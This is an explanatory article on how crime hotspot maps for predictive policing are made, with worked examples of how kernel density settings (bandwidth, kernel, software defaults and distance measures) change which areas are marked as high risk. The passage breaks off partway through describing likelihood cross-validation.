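# Crime hotspot maps in predictive policing: how the choice of settings changes the areas marked as high risk

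## What is a crime hotspot map, and what do police do with it?

A crime hotspot map marks, usually in a warm colour, the areas where recorded crime has been unusually dense. These areas are called hotspots. Police forces use the maps mainly to decide where to send patrols. They reason that crime clusters in a small number of places and mostly stays there, so last year's hotspots are a fair guess at next year's.

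The map-maker has to decide how many months of crime to include, how far around each crime the map should show a raised risk, and how much crime an area needs to be marked as high risk. These and any other choices the map-maker makes are the map's settings. Two analysts who use the same crime records but different settings can mark different streets.

### A few streets hold much of the crime

In 1989, Lawrence Sherman and colleagues reported that half of a year's calls to the Minneapolis police came from 3.3 per cent of the city's addresses and intersections. Many accounts of hotspots still start with this finding, including the Niskanen Center's *To stop the surge in violent crimes first fix the places*. *The Criminal Careers of Places*, an early study of Seattle, credits Sherman's team with first using the term "hot spots" for places of crime, though other researchers had documented the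 clustering since the 1970s.

The best-known figures come from Seattle, where David Weisburd, Elizabeth Groff and Sue-Ming Yang studied 1,697,212 crime reports from 1989 to 2004 across 24,023 street segments. A segment is both sides of a street between two intersections. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Block by Block* (2011), half of the crime fell on 5 to 6 per cent of the segments, or roughly 1,200 to 1,450 of them. One per cent, about 240 segments with chronically high crime, accounted for more than a fifth of the city's total. Most segments kept much the same crime rate throughout. This stability matters as much as the clustering, because a map of past crime helps police plan patrols only if crime stays in the same places. But crime rose significantly on many Seattle streets during a period of general decline, as Weisburd and colleagues point out in their work for the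 Manhattan Institute.

The Seattle team also found that in neighbourhoods with a bad reputation, a few blocks had high crime rates while others nearby had little or no crime. A map that spreads each crime over several blocks can therefore colour streets where no crime has happened.

Weisburd later proposed a "law of crime concentration", which holds that the percentage of places accounting for a given share of a city's crime varies little between cities or from year to year. Across eight cities, half of the crime occurred on between 2.1 and 6 per cent of street segments. In slides for the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, Wire (2026) gives practitioners rounded figures from a later review, with about a quarter of crime at 1 per cent of places and about half at 5 per cent.

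Percentages like these need a check for how rare the crime is. Seattle averaged more than four reports per segment per year, so an even spread would have put some crime on nearly every block, and the clustering is plainly not a side effect of having too few crimes to go round. A newer British figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The Home Office's *Protecting Lives, Building Hope* (2026), the interior ministry's plan to halve knife crime, divides England and Wales into nearly 1.5 million hexagons of about 0.1 square kilometres each and reports that all recorded knife crime falls in less than 2.5 per cent of them. But police there record only a little over 50,000 knife offences a year. If the analysis covers one year, as the plan's published maps do, then those offences could have filled only about 3.5 per cent of the hexagons even if no two had happened in the same one. (Smaller hexagons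 would have made the percentage smaller still, with no change in where anyone got hurt.)

On those numbers, a share just under 2.5 per cent means that the average hexagon with any knife crime had one or two offences in the year. In its April 2026 announcement, *Knife crime hotspots to see surge in police operations*, the government said that the vast majority of knife crime happens repeatedly on the same streets. That is hard to reconcile with so few offences per hexagon, unless the repeats show up only over several years. Knife crime does cluster, and the plan includes maps of Soho and central Birmingham as examples, but the 2.5 per cent figure isn't good evidence of it.

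### Hot spots policing

Hot spots policing concentrates police effort on the small places with the most crime. If half of a city's crime happens on a twentieth of its streets, a force that spreads its officers evenly will put most of them where there is little crime. The National Institute of Justice concluded from Seattle's example that a force might prevent as much crime with fewer targets if it picked out individual street segments rather than covering whole neighbourhoods.

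The College of Policing's guidance for forces, *Hot spots policing*, describes a hot spot as a small area where crime occurs often enough to be predictable. It can be a building, a bus stop or a street segment, and an officer standing in the centre should be able to see most of it. The Home Office's hexagons are roughly 340 metres across. In a built-up area, many of them would be too big for an officer to see most of from the centre, so someone still has to find the hot spot within the hexagon.

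Officers use different tactics in hotspots. The standard one is visible patrol, which is meant to deter would-be offenders. But the College of Policing defines hot spots policing by its targeting and leaves the tactics open, so the term also covers crackdowns on disorder and problem-oriented policing, in which police work out why crime keeps recurring at a spot and address the cause. The College's summary of the research draws on a review of 65 studies. In *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a July 2026 analysis from the R Street Institute, a think tank, Jillian Snider rates the evidence for hot spots policing among the strongest in criminology. However, most of this evidence is about what police activity achieves in a hotspot, so it is less help to an analyst deciding which map to draw.

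### Predicting places and predicting people

Place-based predictive policing forecasts where crime is likely to occur, rather than who is likely to commit it. Snider treats it as a natural extension of hot spots policing. The two are hard to separate because an analyst who uses last year's crimes to place next week's patrols is already making a forecast, even if the police don't call it one.

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, sorted predictive methods into four categories in a 2013 guide that Snider calls the field's foundational text. Three aim to predict where and when crimes will occur, who will offend, and who will become a victim. The fourth identifies who committed a past crime, which is more an aid to detectives than a forecast. According to the R Street Institute, two broad types emerged in practice, one focused on locations and the other on individuals.

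Person-based predictive policing singles out individuals, whereas a hotspot map marks areas without naming anyone. Techdirt's September 2026 coverage of predictive policing describes a person-based example from the United States, drawing on an investigation by Joseph Cox of 404 Media into units of the Border Patrol. These units analyse people's financial activity and other data, then pass leads to local police, who pull particular drivers over without suspecting them of any specific crime.

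A hotspot map marks places, but it also affects which people the police are likely to stop. The Home Office wants forces to make stop and search, the power to search people whom officers suspect of carrying stolen or prohibited items, part of their work in knife crime hotspots. People who live in a marked area, or walk through it to the bus, are more likely to meet the police there. When a change of settings moves the area, it also changes who those people are.

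### From a reported crime to a patrol

Suppose a thief grabs a woman's phone on a Friday evening as she walks home from a railway station. If she reports the theft, an officer records the type of offence, the time and the place. A crime that nobody reports usually won't appear on a map.

An analyst chooses the first settings when selecting records for the map. One setting is which offences to include, since a map of robberies and a map of all thefts may peak on different street corners. Another is the data window, the span of past months or years whose crimes the map includes. If the window is the last three months, the phone theft drops out by the following spring.

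The next step is geocoding, which turns a written address into map coordinates. If the address is vague, such as "outside the station", the software may put the crime at the entrance, in the middle of the building or halfway along the road. Some records will match badly or not at all. The analyst can correct them by hand, accept an approximate location or leave them out.

The result is a scatter of dots. Kernel density estimation (KDE), the most common way to get from dots to areas, spreads each recorded crime over the surrounding ground and adds up the results to give a smooth density surface. Several settings enter at this one link:

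- The bandwidth is the distance over which each crime spreads. Mapping software often labels it the search radius.
- The kernel is the formula for how a crime's weight falls off with distance.
- The cell size is the width of the grid squares for which the software calculates and displays the density.

With a bandwidth of 100 metres, the phone theft raises the risk shown on the map for little more than the station forecourt. Widening the bandwidth to 500 metres also slightly raises the risk shown for streets where the victim never went.

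A density surface has no boundaries, so to define areas for patrol the analyst sets a threshold, the density above which an area counts as a hotspot. Often this isn't a deliberate choice, because mapping software sorts the density values into colour bands by some rule (the classification method), and the top band becomes the hotspot. Neighbouring cells above the threshold join into marked areas, which the analyst may trim, merge or drop to suit the number of officers on shift. A supervisor then turns these areas into orders that specify where and when to patrol and how many officers to send. The map the officers receive doesn't show how the marked areas might have moved under a different bandwidth.

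Some forces skip the density surface. In its guide on serious violence, the College of Policing tells forces to take equal-sized areas, rank them by their level of crime and target those at the top. This method needs no bandwidth or kernel, but forces still have to choose the cell size, the data window, the offences and the threshold, which is now how far down the ranking to go. The hexagon map is of this type. According to its footnotes, the colour bands do not cover equal intervals, and the Home Office left out some hexagons with very few incidents for data protection reasons, so a blank hexagon does not necessarily mean no knife crime. The Home Office has not checked the quality of the location data with individual forces, and it advises caution with the results.

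Police and their partners may have a good deal of work to do between mapping a hotspot and patrolling it. *Forces to be given mapping technology to tackle knife crime hotspots* (Police Professional, 2026) reports that, to get money from the government's fund for knife crime hotspots, forces must agree the areas with the Home Office and then write a plan for solving the problem there. In Brixton, in south London, the mapping tool picked out two hexagons with a high volume of knife crime. Police and the local council then worked out for themselves which streets and junctions mattered, that mobile phone robberies were the main driver, and where people were stashing knives. Their response included stronger neighbourhood policing, as well as youth outreach, better CCTV and the redesign of sites where people had hidden weapons.

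### From pin maps to forecasting software

Police looked for clusters of crime long before they had computers. IADLEST, an association of directors of police training and standards, dates specialised crime analysis units to the 1950s, when large American departments began to do formally what officers had always done informally. The traditional tool was a wall map with pushpins. Mapping software moved the pins to a screen and at first changed little else. In the late 1990s, 77 per cent of the American departments that mapped crime by computer looked for hotspots, and 86 per cent of those found them by eye. Only a quarter used a program that identified them. (An analyst who circles clusters by eye has a threshold too, just not one that anybody can write down.)

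In the late 2000s William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles Police Department, began working with federal officials on forecasting crime from data, and in 2009 the National Institute of Justice funded seven agencies to develop models. The best-known commercial product, PredPol, grew out of a project between the Los Angeles police and Jeff Brantingham, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles. Its algorithm was based partly on a model of earthquake aftershocks, and departments received maps of where it predicted crime that day. In 2019 the company counted 60 American police departments as users. The Los Angeles police had not been able to measure whether PredPol reduced crime, and they stopped using it in April 2020. Two months later Santa Cruz, the company's home city, banned predictive policing. The company renamed itself Geolitica, and in 2023 SoundThinking, which makes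 the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, announced that it was absorbing Geolitica's engineers, patents and customers and that the firm would close at the end of the year.

### Who uses the maps now

Nobody appears to have published a count of US police departments using place-based prediction in 2025 or 2026, and PredPol did not disclose its customers even at its height. R Street Institute's 2026 analysis discusses place-based prediction as a current option with mixed results, and SoundThinking took over Geolitica's customers, presumably to keep serving them. The number of departments that make their own density maps in ordinary mapping software is also unknown.

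Britain has a clearer record, largely because central government pays for the work. The timeline in Wire's slides starts in 2021–22 with the Grip fund, which provided £30 million for hot spots policing in 18 forces. Each force chose its own map units. Some used small squares or hexagons, while others used whole electoral wards or shapes that analysts drew around particular streets, so the size of a "hotspot" varied considerably across the country. Interest has continued since then, and a webinar on the subject in April 2026 drew more than 130 people from police forces and universities, according to the N8 Policing Research Partnership's *Hotspot Policing* (2026).

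That same month the Home Office shared its hexagon map with forces and put £26.25 million into work in 27 police force areas that together account for 90 per cent of knife crime in England and Wales. The money is for more patrols, CCTV cameras, live facial recognition and knife-detecting arches in the hotspots. Amnesty International UK, a critic of the technology, reports in *Police forces ‘supercharging racism’ with crime predicting tech* that almost three-quarters of UK forces use predictive systems. That figure covers both place-based and person-based tools, so the share using hotspot maps could be lower.

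Science & Technology in Policing's *UKRI Launch a £50m Research and Innovation Programme to Make Britain's Streets Safer* (2026) describes plans for the next version of the national map, which will use AI to pick out concentrations of theft, retail crime, anti-social behaviour and violence against women and girls, as well as knife crime, street by street across England and Wales. Ministers want it in service by 2030. Officials already use hotspots to target advertising as well as patrols. The Home Office's *‘No Place for Knives’ campaign launches in London hotspots* (2026) announced in November that advertisements against carrying knives would go up on billboards and social media in Westminster and Croydon.

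## How does kernel density estimation turn recorded crimes into a map?

The simplest way to map crime density is to divide a city into squares and count the crimes in each one. The map then depends on where the edges of the squares fall. If the grid is shifted by half a square, a cluster that filled one square may be split between two, so that neither stands out. KDE avoids this by centring a small mound on each crime and adding the mounds together.

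The statisticians Murray Rosenblatt (1956) and Emanuel Parzen (1962) introduced kernel density estimation for data of any kind. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (Moews, 2025), a study of Chicago, lists it among the established and easily accessible methods that dominate criminology and police practice.

### From dots to a density surface

The software works through the map cell by cell:

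1. It lays a grid of square cells over the study area.
2. It measures the distance from the centre of a cell to each recorded crime.
3. It uses the kernel to turn each distance into a weight.
4. It adds up the weights. The total is the cell's density, in crimes per square kilometre.
5. It colours the cell according to its density.

As a formula, the density at a cell centre x is

density(x) = K(d₁) + K(d₂) + … + K(dₙ)

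where d₁ to dₙ are the distances from x to each of the n crimes and K is the kernel. Much crime mapping uses the quartic kernel. With a bandwidth of h, a crime at distance d adds

K(d) = (3/(πh²))(1 − d²/h²)² if d is less than h, and nothing otherwise.

The factor 3/(πh²) keeps the volume under each mound at exactly one, so a crime counts as one crime however widely the analyst spreads it. A wider mound has to be a lower one. (Textbooks usually divide the sum by n as well, as do Govorov, Beconytė and Gienko (2023), in *Trivariate Kernel Density Estimation of Spatiotemporal Crime Events*. That gives a probability density instead of a number of crimes per square kilometre, but the ranking of places stays the same.)

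For a single crime and a bandwidth of 100 metres, or 0.1 km, the density at the spot where the crime happened is 3/(π × 0.01), or about 95 crimes per square kilometre. Fifty metres away, the second bracket is (1 − 0.25)², or 0.56, and the density drops to about 54. At 90 metres it is about 3, and from 100 metres outwards it is zero. One crime can produce a density of 95 because density is a rate, just as a car can travel at 60 kilometres an hour on a two-minute trip. The software spreads the crime over a circle of only about 0.03 square kilometres.

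The commercial mapping package ArcGIS uses this kernel. According to ArcGIS's *How Calculate Density works*, the software calculates the density only at cell centres, so a peak that falls between two centres looks lower on the map than it is. An analyst can also give some crimes more weight than others. A record with a weight of three raises the surface as much as three separate crimes at the same point.

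The map's colours affect how officers read it. According to the National Institute of Justice, a uniformly shaded district implies that risk is equal throughout and drops suddenly at the border, whereas a graded surface implies that risk is highest at the centre and tapers off, which draws police attention to the centre. Whether that centre matches where crimes were concentrated depends on the bandwidth.

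### The common kernels

Kernels differ in the shape of the mound. These are the ones a reader of crime-mapping papers is most likely to meet, written for a flat map:

| Kernel | What a crime adds at distance d | Shape of the mound |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (Gaussian) | (1/(2πh²)) exp(−d²/(2h²)) | A bell that never quite reaches zero |
| Quartic | (3/(πh²))(1 − d²/h²)² up to h | A bell that ends at h |
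| Triangular (linear) | (3/(πh²))(1 − d/h) up to h | A cone |
| Uniform (top-hat) | 1/(πh²) up to h | A flat disc with a sheer edge |

The uniform kernel is the easiest to interpret, because it counts the crimes within h metres and divides by the area of the circle. But a cell's density jumps whenever a crime crosses the edge of that circle. *A Review of Kernel Density Estimation with Applications to Econometrics* (Zambom and Dias, 2012) compared a uniform kernel with a smoother one on the pay of 200 American chief executives. The uniform kernel produced several small bumps that were probably noise.

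### Two places, two bandwidths

Suppose an analyst uses the quartic kernel to map crime in a town with two trouble spots. Place A is a single address with three crimes. Place B, a kilometre away, has six crimes evenly spaced on a circle with a radius of 150 metres, perhaps on the streets around a small park.

At a bandwidth of 100 metres, the three mounds at A stack exactly, so the density there is three times the peak of a single mound, or about 286 crimes per square kilometre. The crimes at B are 150 metres from their nearest neighbours, too far for one mound to reach the top of the next, so the density at B peaks at about 95. B appears on the map as a ring of six small bumps with nothing in the middle. A is the town's top hotspot, with a peak density three times that of B.

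With a bandwidth of 300 metres, each mound is one-ninth as high, and the density at A falls to about 32. The mounds of all six crimes at B now reach the centre of their circle. Each adds (1 − 150²/300²)², or 56 per cent, of its full height there, which brings the density to about 36. This makes B the top hotspot, a kilometre from A, although the crime records are the same.

| Bandwidth | Peak at A (crimes per km²) | Peak at B (crimes per km²) |
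|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 286 | 95 |
| 200 m | 72 | 36 |
| 300 m | 32 | 36 |
| 500 m | 11 | 19 |

The switch happens when six partial contributions equal three full ones, so 6(1 − 150²/h²)² = 3, which gives h as about 277 metres.

Both maps are reasonable. The narrow bandwidth is useful for finding the single spot with the most crime, where the remedy might be a better lock or a conversation with the landlord. To find the few blocks with the most crime, perhaps to plan a foot patrol, the wide bandwidth is a better fit. B has twice as many crimes as A, so we should expect at least one reasonable map to rank it first.

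Still, the wide map is easy to misuse. If the analyst sets the threshold at 30 crimes per square kilometre, the hotspot at B is a disc with a radius of about 95 metres, and all six crimes lie outside it. An officer who parks at its centre is 150 metres from each of them. The centre could reasonably be the best place to wait if the next crime might happen anywhere round the park, but that is an assumption about offenders, which the analyst builds into the map by choosing a wide bandwidth.

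Real cities have places like Place A. *Multi-Scale Spatio-Temporal Exploratory Analysis of Urban Vehicle Theft* (Jobanputra, Mohler and colleagues, 2026) examines 521,098 stolen vehicles in Los Angeles. In the strongest hotspot, a census tract beside the international airport, 22.4 per cent of thefts had exactly the same coordinates, compared with 5.3 per cent in the median tract, probably because of rental car parking.

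Some crimes share a point on the map only because of how they were recorded. *Using kernel methods to visualise crime data* (Martin and Ralphs, 2013) mapped vehicle crime in London using public data that placed each offence at the centre of its postcode. Three crimes at one point could have happened at three different places within the postcode, but a narrow bandwidth would turn them into a single intense spot.

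One way to handle the problem of scale is to compare many bandwidths instead of choosing one. Zambom and Dias describe a technique called SiZer, which smooths the same data by different amounts and tests at each level whether the slopes are steeper than chance would produce. A feature may be detectable at one level but not at another. SiZer handles data along a line, so a map would need its two-dimensional counterpart. *Advanced Distribution Theory for Significance in Scale Space* (2025) improves the tests for that version so that they keep false alarms to the intended rate.

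### Undersmoothing and oversmoothing

In the two-place example, the recorded crimes are treated as complete information about risk, but a forecaster treats them as a sample. The underlying pattern of risk that produced last year's crimes could have produced different ones by chance. A density surface can get that pattern wrong in two ways.

If the bandwidth is too narrow, the map reflects chance variation in where crimes happened that year. This is undersmoothing, and statisticians call the resulting error variance, because the map would vary a great deal if the year could run again. *A Spatio-Temporal Kernel Density Estimation Framework for Predictive Crime Hotspot Mapping* (2020) describes the typical result as small, spiky hotspots. Too wide a bandwidth, or oversmoothing, flattens real peaks and raises the estimates for the quiet streets between them. Statisticians call this error bias,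 because it would recur in the same direction in every rerun.

Chen (2017), in *A Tutorial on Kernel Density Estimation and Recent Advances*, gives approximate formulas for both. For a map, which has two dimensions, they come to:

- bias ≈ (a constant) × h² × (how sharply the true density curves at that point)
- variance ≈ (a constant) × (the true density at that point) / (nh²)

The constants in the bias and variance depend only on the kernel, so doubling the bandwidth cuts the variance to a quarter and makes the bias four times as large. More crimes reduce the variance without changing the bias, so an analyst with more data can use a narrower bandwidth. Both errors are largest at hotspots, because the density there is high and curves sharply.

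Chance can decide which place ranks highest. At 300 metres, place B leads A by 36 to 32, but if one of B's six victims had not called the police, its centre would have come to about 30 and A would have been the top hotspot again. Spatstat, a package for the statistical language R, can calculate a standard error for each density by treating crimes as independent random events. This gives about 18 for A and 15 for B, so a gap of 4 means very little. These are small numbers of crimes, but an analyst who maps one type of offence over a few weeks may have no more than that on any given street.

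In March 2011, police recorded 25 vehicle crimes on a single road in Camden, north London, and Martin and Ralphs's smoothed map showed a hotspot there. To reduce the effect of such spikes, they tried averaging over the whole half-year and then over neighbouring months. The hotspot remained both times, although vehicle crime had not been consistently high on that road and the March offences were a poor guide to vehicle crime there in April.

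Oversmoothing is harder to spot, because a smooth map looks convincing. Jobanputra and colleagues mapped the density of vehicle thefts in Los Angeles using a normal kernel with a bandwidth of 500 metres, and found that only 7.6 per cent of the density moved between 2002–2009 and 2010–2017. This is good evidence that the broad geography of vehicle theft is stable, but it reveals little about individual streets, because a surface this smooth barely changes when a cluster moves two blocks.

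It is also difficult to find one bandwidth that suits the whole map. A value that works in a crowded centre may leave isolated dots on the outskirts, and a value large enough to join them blurs the centre. Govorov and colleagues, who mapped violent crime across Lithuania, describe an adaptive form of KDE that smooths less where crimes are dense and more where they are sparse. Statisticians have also devised many rules for choosing h from the data, most of which aim to minimise bias and variance together.

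### The same number of metres under different kernels

Statisticians generally say that the choice of kernel hardly matters, which is true if the analyst adjusts the bandwidth to suit each kernel. Chen writes that the difference in error between common kernels is usually very small and that most of the literature ignores it. Changing the kernel without adjusting the bandwidth, h, does matter, because h has different meanings in different kernel formulas.

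In the normal kernel, h is the standard deviation, the usual measure of how far a distribution spreads from its centre. About 39 per cent of each crime's weight lies within h metres of it, and the rest lies further out. In the quartic kernel, h is the outer limit and most of the weight sits well inside. Its standard deviation in each direction is h/√8, or about 0.35h. The two-place example shows the effect:

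| Kernel | Standard deviation in each direction | Bandwidth at which B overtakes A |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | h | 127 m |
| Uniform | 0.50h | 150 m |
| Quartic | 0.35h | 277 m |
| Triangular | 0.39h | 300 m |

At a bandwidth of 200 metres, A ranks above B by two to one with a quartic kernel, but B ranks above A by 18 to 12 with a normal kernel. Converting every bandwidth to a standard deviation brings the points where the ranking switches closer together, to between 75 and 127 metres, though the kernel's shape still makes some difference.

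The conversion matters when comparing published maps. An analyst using a quartic kernel would need a bandwidth of about 1,400 metres to match the smoothing in the Los Angeles study. Entering the study's figure of 500 metres into ArcGIS would produce a surface with about a third of the spread.

The same kernel and bandwidth can produce different maps in different software, because packages define bandwidth differently. In ArcGIS, the search radius is the distance at which the quartic mound reaches zero. In spatstat, according to R Documentation's *Kernel Smoothed Intensity of Point Pattern*, the bandwidth is always the kernel's standard deviation, and the package scales any named kernel to match. Its quartic kernel with a bandwidth of 100 metres therefore reaches out to 283 metres, just beyond the switching point. Two analysts could both report "quartic, 100 metres" for the same town, and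 one would have A as the top hotspot by three to one while the other had B narrowly ahead.

The Python library scikit-learn uses a third convention. In the formulas in its *Density Estimation*, h is the standard deviation of the normal kernel and the outer limit of the uniform and triangular kernels. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which simulates policing in Baltimore, uses this library for its KDE. Anyone reproducing a map made this way needs to know the kernel and the software as well as the bandwidth.

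### Distance, barriers and edges

All of these formulas use the distance between a crime and a cell, which can be measured in more than one way. Most crime maps use straight-line, or Euclidean, distance. Manhattan distance is the sum of the east–west and north–south legs, which is how far a pedestrian would walk on a grid of streets. Chebyshev distance is the longer of the two legs. A crime 150 metres east and 150 metres north of a cell is 212 metres away by Euclidean distance, 300 by Manhattan and 150 by Chebyshev. With a quartic kernel and a bandwidth of 200 metres, the crime would count only under Chebyshev distance.

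Haque, Saxena and colleagues (2024) built a crime-mapping tool for Milwaukee in *Are We Asking the Right Questions?* that offered users all three, along with four kernels and four bandwidths. The default bandwidth was 0.005, presumably in degrees of latitude and longitude. At Milwaukee's latitude, that is about 550 metres north to south but about 400 east to west, so a circle drawn by the software would cover an oval area on the ground.

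Straight-line distances also cross obstacles that people have to go round. If a river separates two streets, a robbery on one bank raises the density on the other, even when the nearest bridge is a mile away. ArcGIS lets the analyst draw barriers and then measures the distance round them. Whether to treat a river, railway or motorway as a barrier is another setting, and the right choice may differ between a burglar on foot and a car thief.

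Near the edge of the map, some of each crime's weight falls outside the study area. A crime right beside a straight boundary loses half its weight this way, which makes places along the edge look safer than they are. Spatstat corrects for this by default, dividing the density at each point by the share of the kernel centred there that lies inside the study area. No crimes are missing beyond a coastline, but beyond a border between two police forces there are crimes whose records the neighbouring force holds. The correction then relies on a guess that crime on the far side is similar to crime on the near side.

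*Fast boundary-aware spatial intensity estimation on complex domains* (Nakagawa, Takanashi and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems on the Hawaiian island of Oahu, where many thefts happen close to the shore. Standard KDE puts some of the density in the sea. Rescaling the kernel keeps the density on land but still smooths in straight lines across water, so a theft on one side of a bay raises the density on the other. The paper's method treats each crime as a spot of heat that spreads through the island and cannot cross the coastline. Earlier versions were slow because they solved the heat equation again for every new map. The new method computes the island's geometry once and can then produce new maps in seconds.

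### Crime density and risk per person

A density surface shows crimes per square kilometre, not how likely any one person is to become a victim. Suppose 500 people a day pass Place A and 10,000 pass Place B. If three crimes occur at A and six at B, someone passing A faces ten times the risk of someone passing B, whichever bandwidth the analyst picks.

A density map would show hotspots where people gather even if everyone in the city faced the same risk. Moews found that in the Loop, Chicago's business and entertainment district, very high densities of crime can produce narrow clusters that mostly reflect where people gather. To compensate, Moews stretched the distances between crimes in dense areas and shrank them in sparse ones before looking for clusters.

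The more common remedy is to map a rate. Govorov and colleagues set out the standard version, which makes one density surface for crimes and another for the people at risk, then divides the first by the second. Martin and Ralphs did something similar in London. Their maps look just like density maps but show a weighted average of crimes per postcode, which is a kind of rate.

The better measure depends on the purpose. A patrol covers ground, so a sergeant who wants officers within reach of as many crimes as possible should look at density. A resident wondering whether it is safe to walk home, or a council comparing neighbourhoods, needs a rate. However, it can be hard to find the right number to divide by. The people at risk of robbery outside a station are its passengers, but a census counts only those who live nearby. Dividing by residents would make almost any station seem much more dangerous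 than it is.

Vehicle theft has the same problem. Jobanputra and colleagues divided thefts by the number of vehicles that local households owned, and warned that this inflates the rate in commercial areas where few people live but many park. Dividing by vehicles instead of residents also made theft appear more strongly linked to poverty. The correlation with a tract's median income was −0.49 for thefts per resident and −0.79 for thefts per household vehicle, where −1 means that theft always falls as income rises. Richer households own more cars, so dividing by cars lowers the rate in richer areas further.

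## How do analysts choose the settings?

No authority tells analysts which bandwidth or cell size to use. Chainey, Tompson and Uhlig (2008), in *The Utility of Hotspot Mapping for Predicting Spatial Patterns of Crime*, compared the common ways of mapping hotspots and found many recommendations but "no universal doctrine" on how to set the two. An analyst can accept the software's default or follow a rule of thumb. With more time, the analyst can use a statistical procedure to find the bandwidth that best fits the recorded crimes, or draw several maps from old data and check which one's high-risk areas contained the most later crime.

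### Software defaults and rules of thumb

Some officers keep the software's default bandwidth, so the formula for that default can determine which streets a force marks. Early versions of ArcGIS, and its predecessor ArcView, took the smallest rectangle that contained all the crimes and divided its shorter side by 30. If the crimes in a town covered 15 kilometres from east to west and 12 from north to south, the default was 400 metres.

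Tying the bandwidth to the size of the map keeps the mounds the same size on the screen, so a map of a county and a map of one district look about equally smooth. But the rule also assumes that crime clusters over longer distances whenever the analyst zooms out. Williamson, McLafferty and colleagues, in *Smoothing Crime Incident Data*, tested it on 873 burglaries that the New York police recorded in southern Brooklyn over 29 days in the summer of 1997. They then cut out a smaller area with 107 of the burglaries and applied the same rules again:

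| Rule for the bandwidth | Southern Brooklyn | Smaller area |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter side divided by 30 | 432 m | 124 m |
| 0.68 × n^(−0.2) × √area | 2,279 m | 1,005 m |
| Average distance to the nearest burglary | 132 m | 117 m |
| Average distance to the 10 nearest | 385 m | 378 m |
| Average distance to the 30 nearest | 689 m | 743 m |

The second rule, in which n is the number of crimes, comes from a 1995 textbook by Trevor Bailey and Anthony Gatrell. On the larger map, it gives a bandwidth 17 times as large as the nearest-burglary rule gives for the same burglaries.

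The drop from 432 to 124 metres is enough to change a map's top hotspot. In the town with three crimes at one address (Place A) and six around a park (Place B), a quartic kernel ranks B first at 432 metres (24 to 15) and A first at 124 metres (186 to 62). An analyst who zoomed in on the district could find that the top hotspot had moved a kilometre.

The old default had other weaknesses. Manhattan is about six times as long as it is wide, so its narrow side alone set the bandwidth. If the geocoding software put a single burglary in the wrong town, that could stretch the rectangle and widen the bandwidth for the whole city. Esri, which makes ArcGIS, printed a version of the Brooklyn article in its customer magazine, ArcUser, including the complaint that dividing by 30 "appears to have no statistical basis".

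Esri replaced the rule in version 10.2.1. According to Esri's *How Kernel Density works*, the software now finds the average position of all the crimes and measures how far each one is from it. It takes the median of those distances, Dm, and their root mean square, which it calls the standard distance, SD. Then

bandwidth = 0.9 × (the smaller of SD and √(1/ln 2) × Dm) × n^(−0.2)

The factor √(1/ln 2), about 1.2, makes the two measures of spread equal when the crimes form a single bell-shaped cloud. If a few records lie far from the rest, SD grows but the median barely changes, so using the smaller measure reduces the effect of those records. The last factor narrows the bandwidth as the number of crimes grows.

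The new default adapts a rule from Bernard Silverman's 1986 textbook on density estimation, and it works best if crime forms a single cluster. In a city with two nightlife districts five kilometres apart, SD mostly reflects the distance between the districts and depends little on the width of either. Silverman chose the 0.9 for a normal kernel. With ArcGIS's quartic kernel, the same value produces only about a third as much smoothing, which partly offsets the rule's tendency to oversmooth a city with several clusters.

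For crimes spread evenly over a square city, the formulas imply that the new default bandwidth is about 2.8 times the old one with 1,000 crimes and 1.7 times with 10,000. For southern Brooklyn's 873 burglaries, the default would rise from 432 metres to roughly 1,200, or somewhat less if the burglaries were concentrated towards the middle. A force that upgraded its software and reran last year's file could therefore get a visibly different map without changing any settings. Esri says users can recover the old value by multiplying the default cell size by 25/3. This works because Esri defines the default cell size as the shorter side of the map divided by 250. An analyst comparing hotspots from before and after the upgrade needs to make that correction or set the same bandwidth by hand for both maps.

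ArcGIS still uses the newer rule, but its default continues to depend on the study area. By the same calculation, the smaller Brooklyn area would have a default of about 540 metres. The default also changes when an analyst weights crimes by seriousness, because n then becomes the sum of the weights. Giving every crime a weight of 10 instead of 1 narrows the default by 37 per cent, even though the crimes are in the same places.

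#### Distance to the nearest crimes

Williamson and colleagues preferred to base the bandwidth on the spacing of the crimes. They averaged the distances from each crime to its k nearest neighbours, then averaged the results over all crimes. In Brooklyn the bandwidth hardly changed when they zoomed in, which is a clear improvement on the old default.

The analyst still has to choose k, and raising it from 1 to 30 increases the bandwidth from 132 to 689 metres. Williamson and colleagues regard this as useful flexibility and advise a larger k for larger datasets. But in the two-place town, raising k from 2 to 5 increases the bandwidth from 100 to about 330 metres and changes the top-ranked place from A to B. In *A Spatio-Temporal Kernel Density Estimation Framework for Predictive Crime Hotspot Mapping*, Yujie Hu and colleagues similarly criticise a study of snatch thefts in Kyoto for using the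 twentieth nearest neighbour, arguing that the number was arbitrary and might not suit other crimes or cities.

Repeat crimes at one address also distort the bandwidth the rule gives. They are zero metres apart, so a file with many of them gets a narrower bandwidth across the whole map, including in districts where crimes are spread out.

#### The distance at which clustering peaks

Analysts can also look for the distance at which crime clusters most. Esri's *Incremental Spatial Autocorrelation* describes a tool that measures whether nearby places have similar amounts of crime, first within a short distance and then within increasingly longer ones. For each distance, the tool gives a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the clustering exceeds the level expected by chance. Esri suggests that a distance where the z-score peaks is often a good radius for its hotspot and density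 tools.

This ties the bandwidth to a measured feature of local crime. But it assumes that the scale of strongest clustering is also the best scale for the map, and the best scale depends on what the map is for. If crime clusters most strongly at two kilometres because the whole city centre is busy, that distance is of little use to a sergeant choosing between streets. There may also be several peaks in the z-score, or none. Esri's *How Incremental Spatial Autocorrelation works* explains that the z-score sometimes keeps rising, most often because the data are already grouped into areas. The user can then try a different setting for the starting distance or the step size.

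### Fitting the bandwidth to the recorded crimes

Likelihood cross-validation chooses a bandwidth by checking how well the other crimes in the file would have predicted each one. It works like this:

1. Pick a candidate bandwidth.
2. Remove one crime and draw the density surface from all the others.
3. Read off the density at the place where the removed crime happened. It will be high if other crimes were close by.
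4. Put the crime back and do the same for every other crime in turn.
5. Take the logarithm of each density and add them up to get the score.
6. Repeat for other bandwidths and keep the one with the highest score.

In symbols, the procedure maximises

score(h) = ln f₋₁(x₁) + ln f₋₂(x₂) + … + ln f₋ₙ(xₙ)

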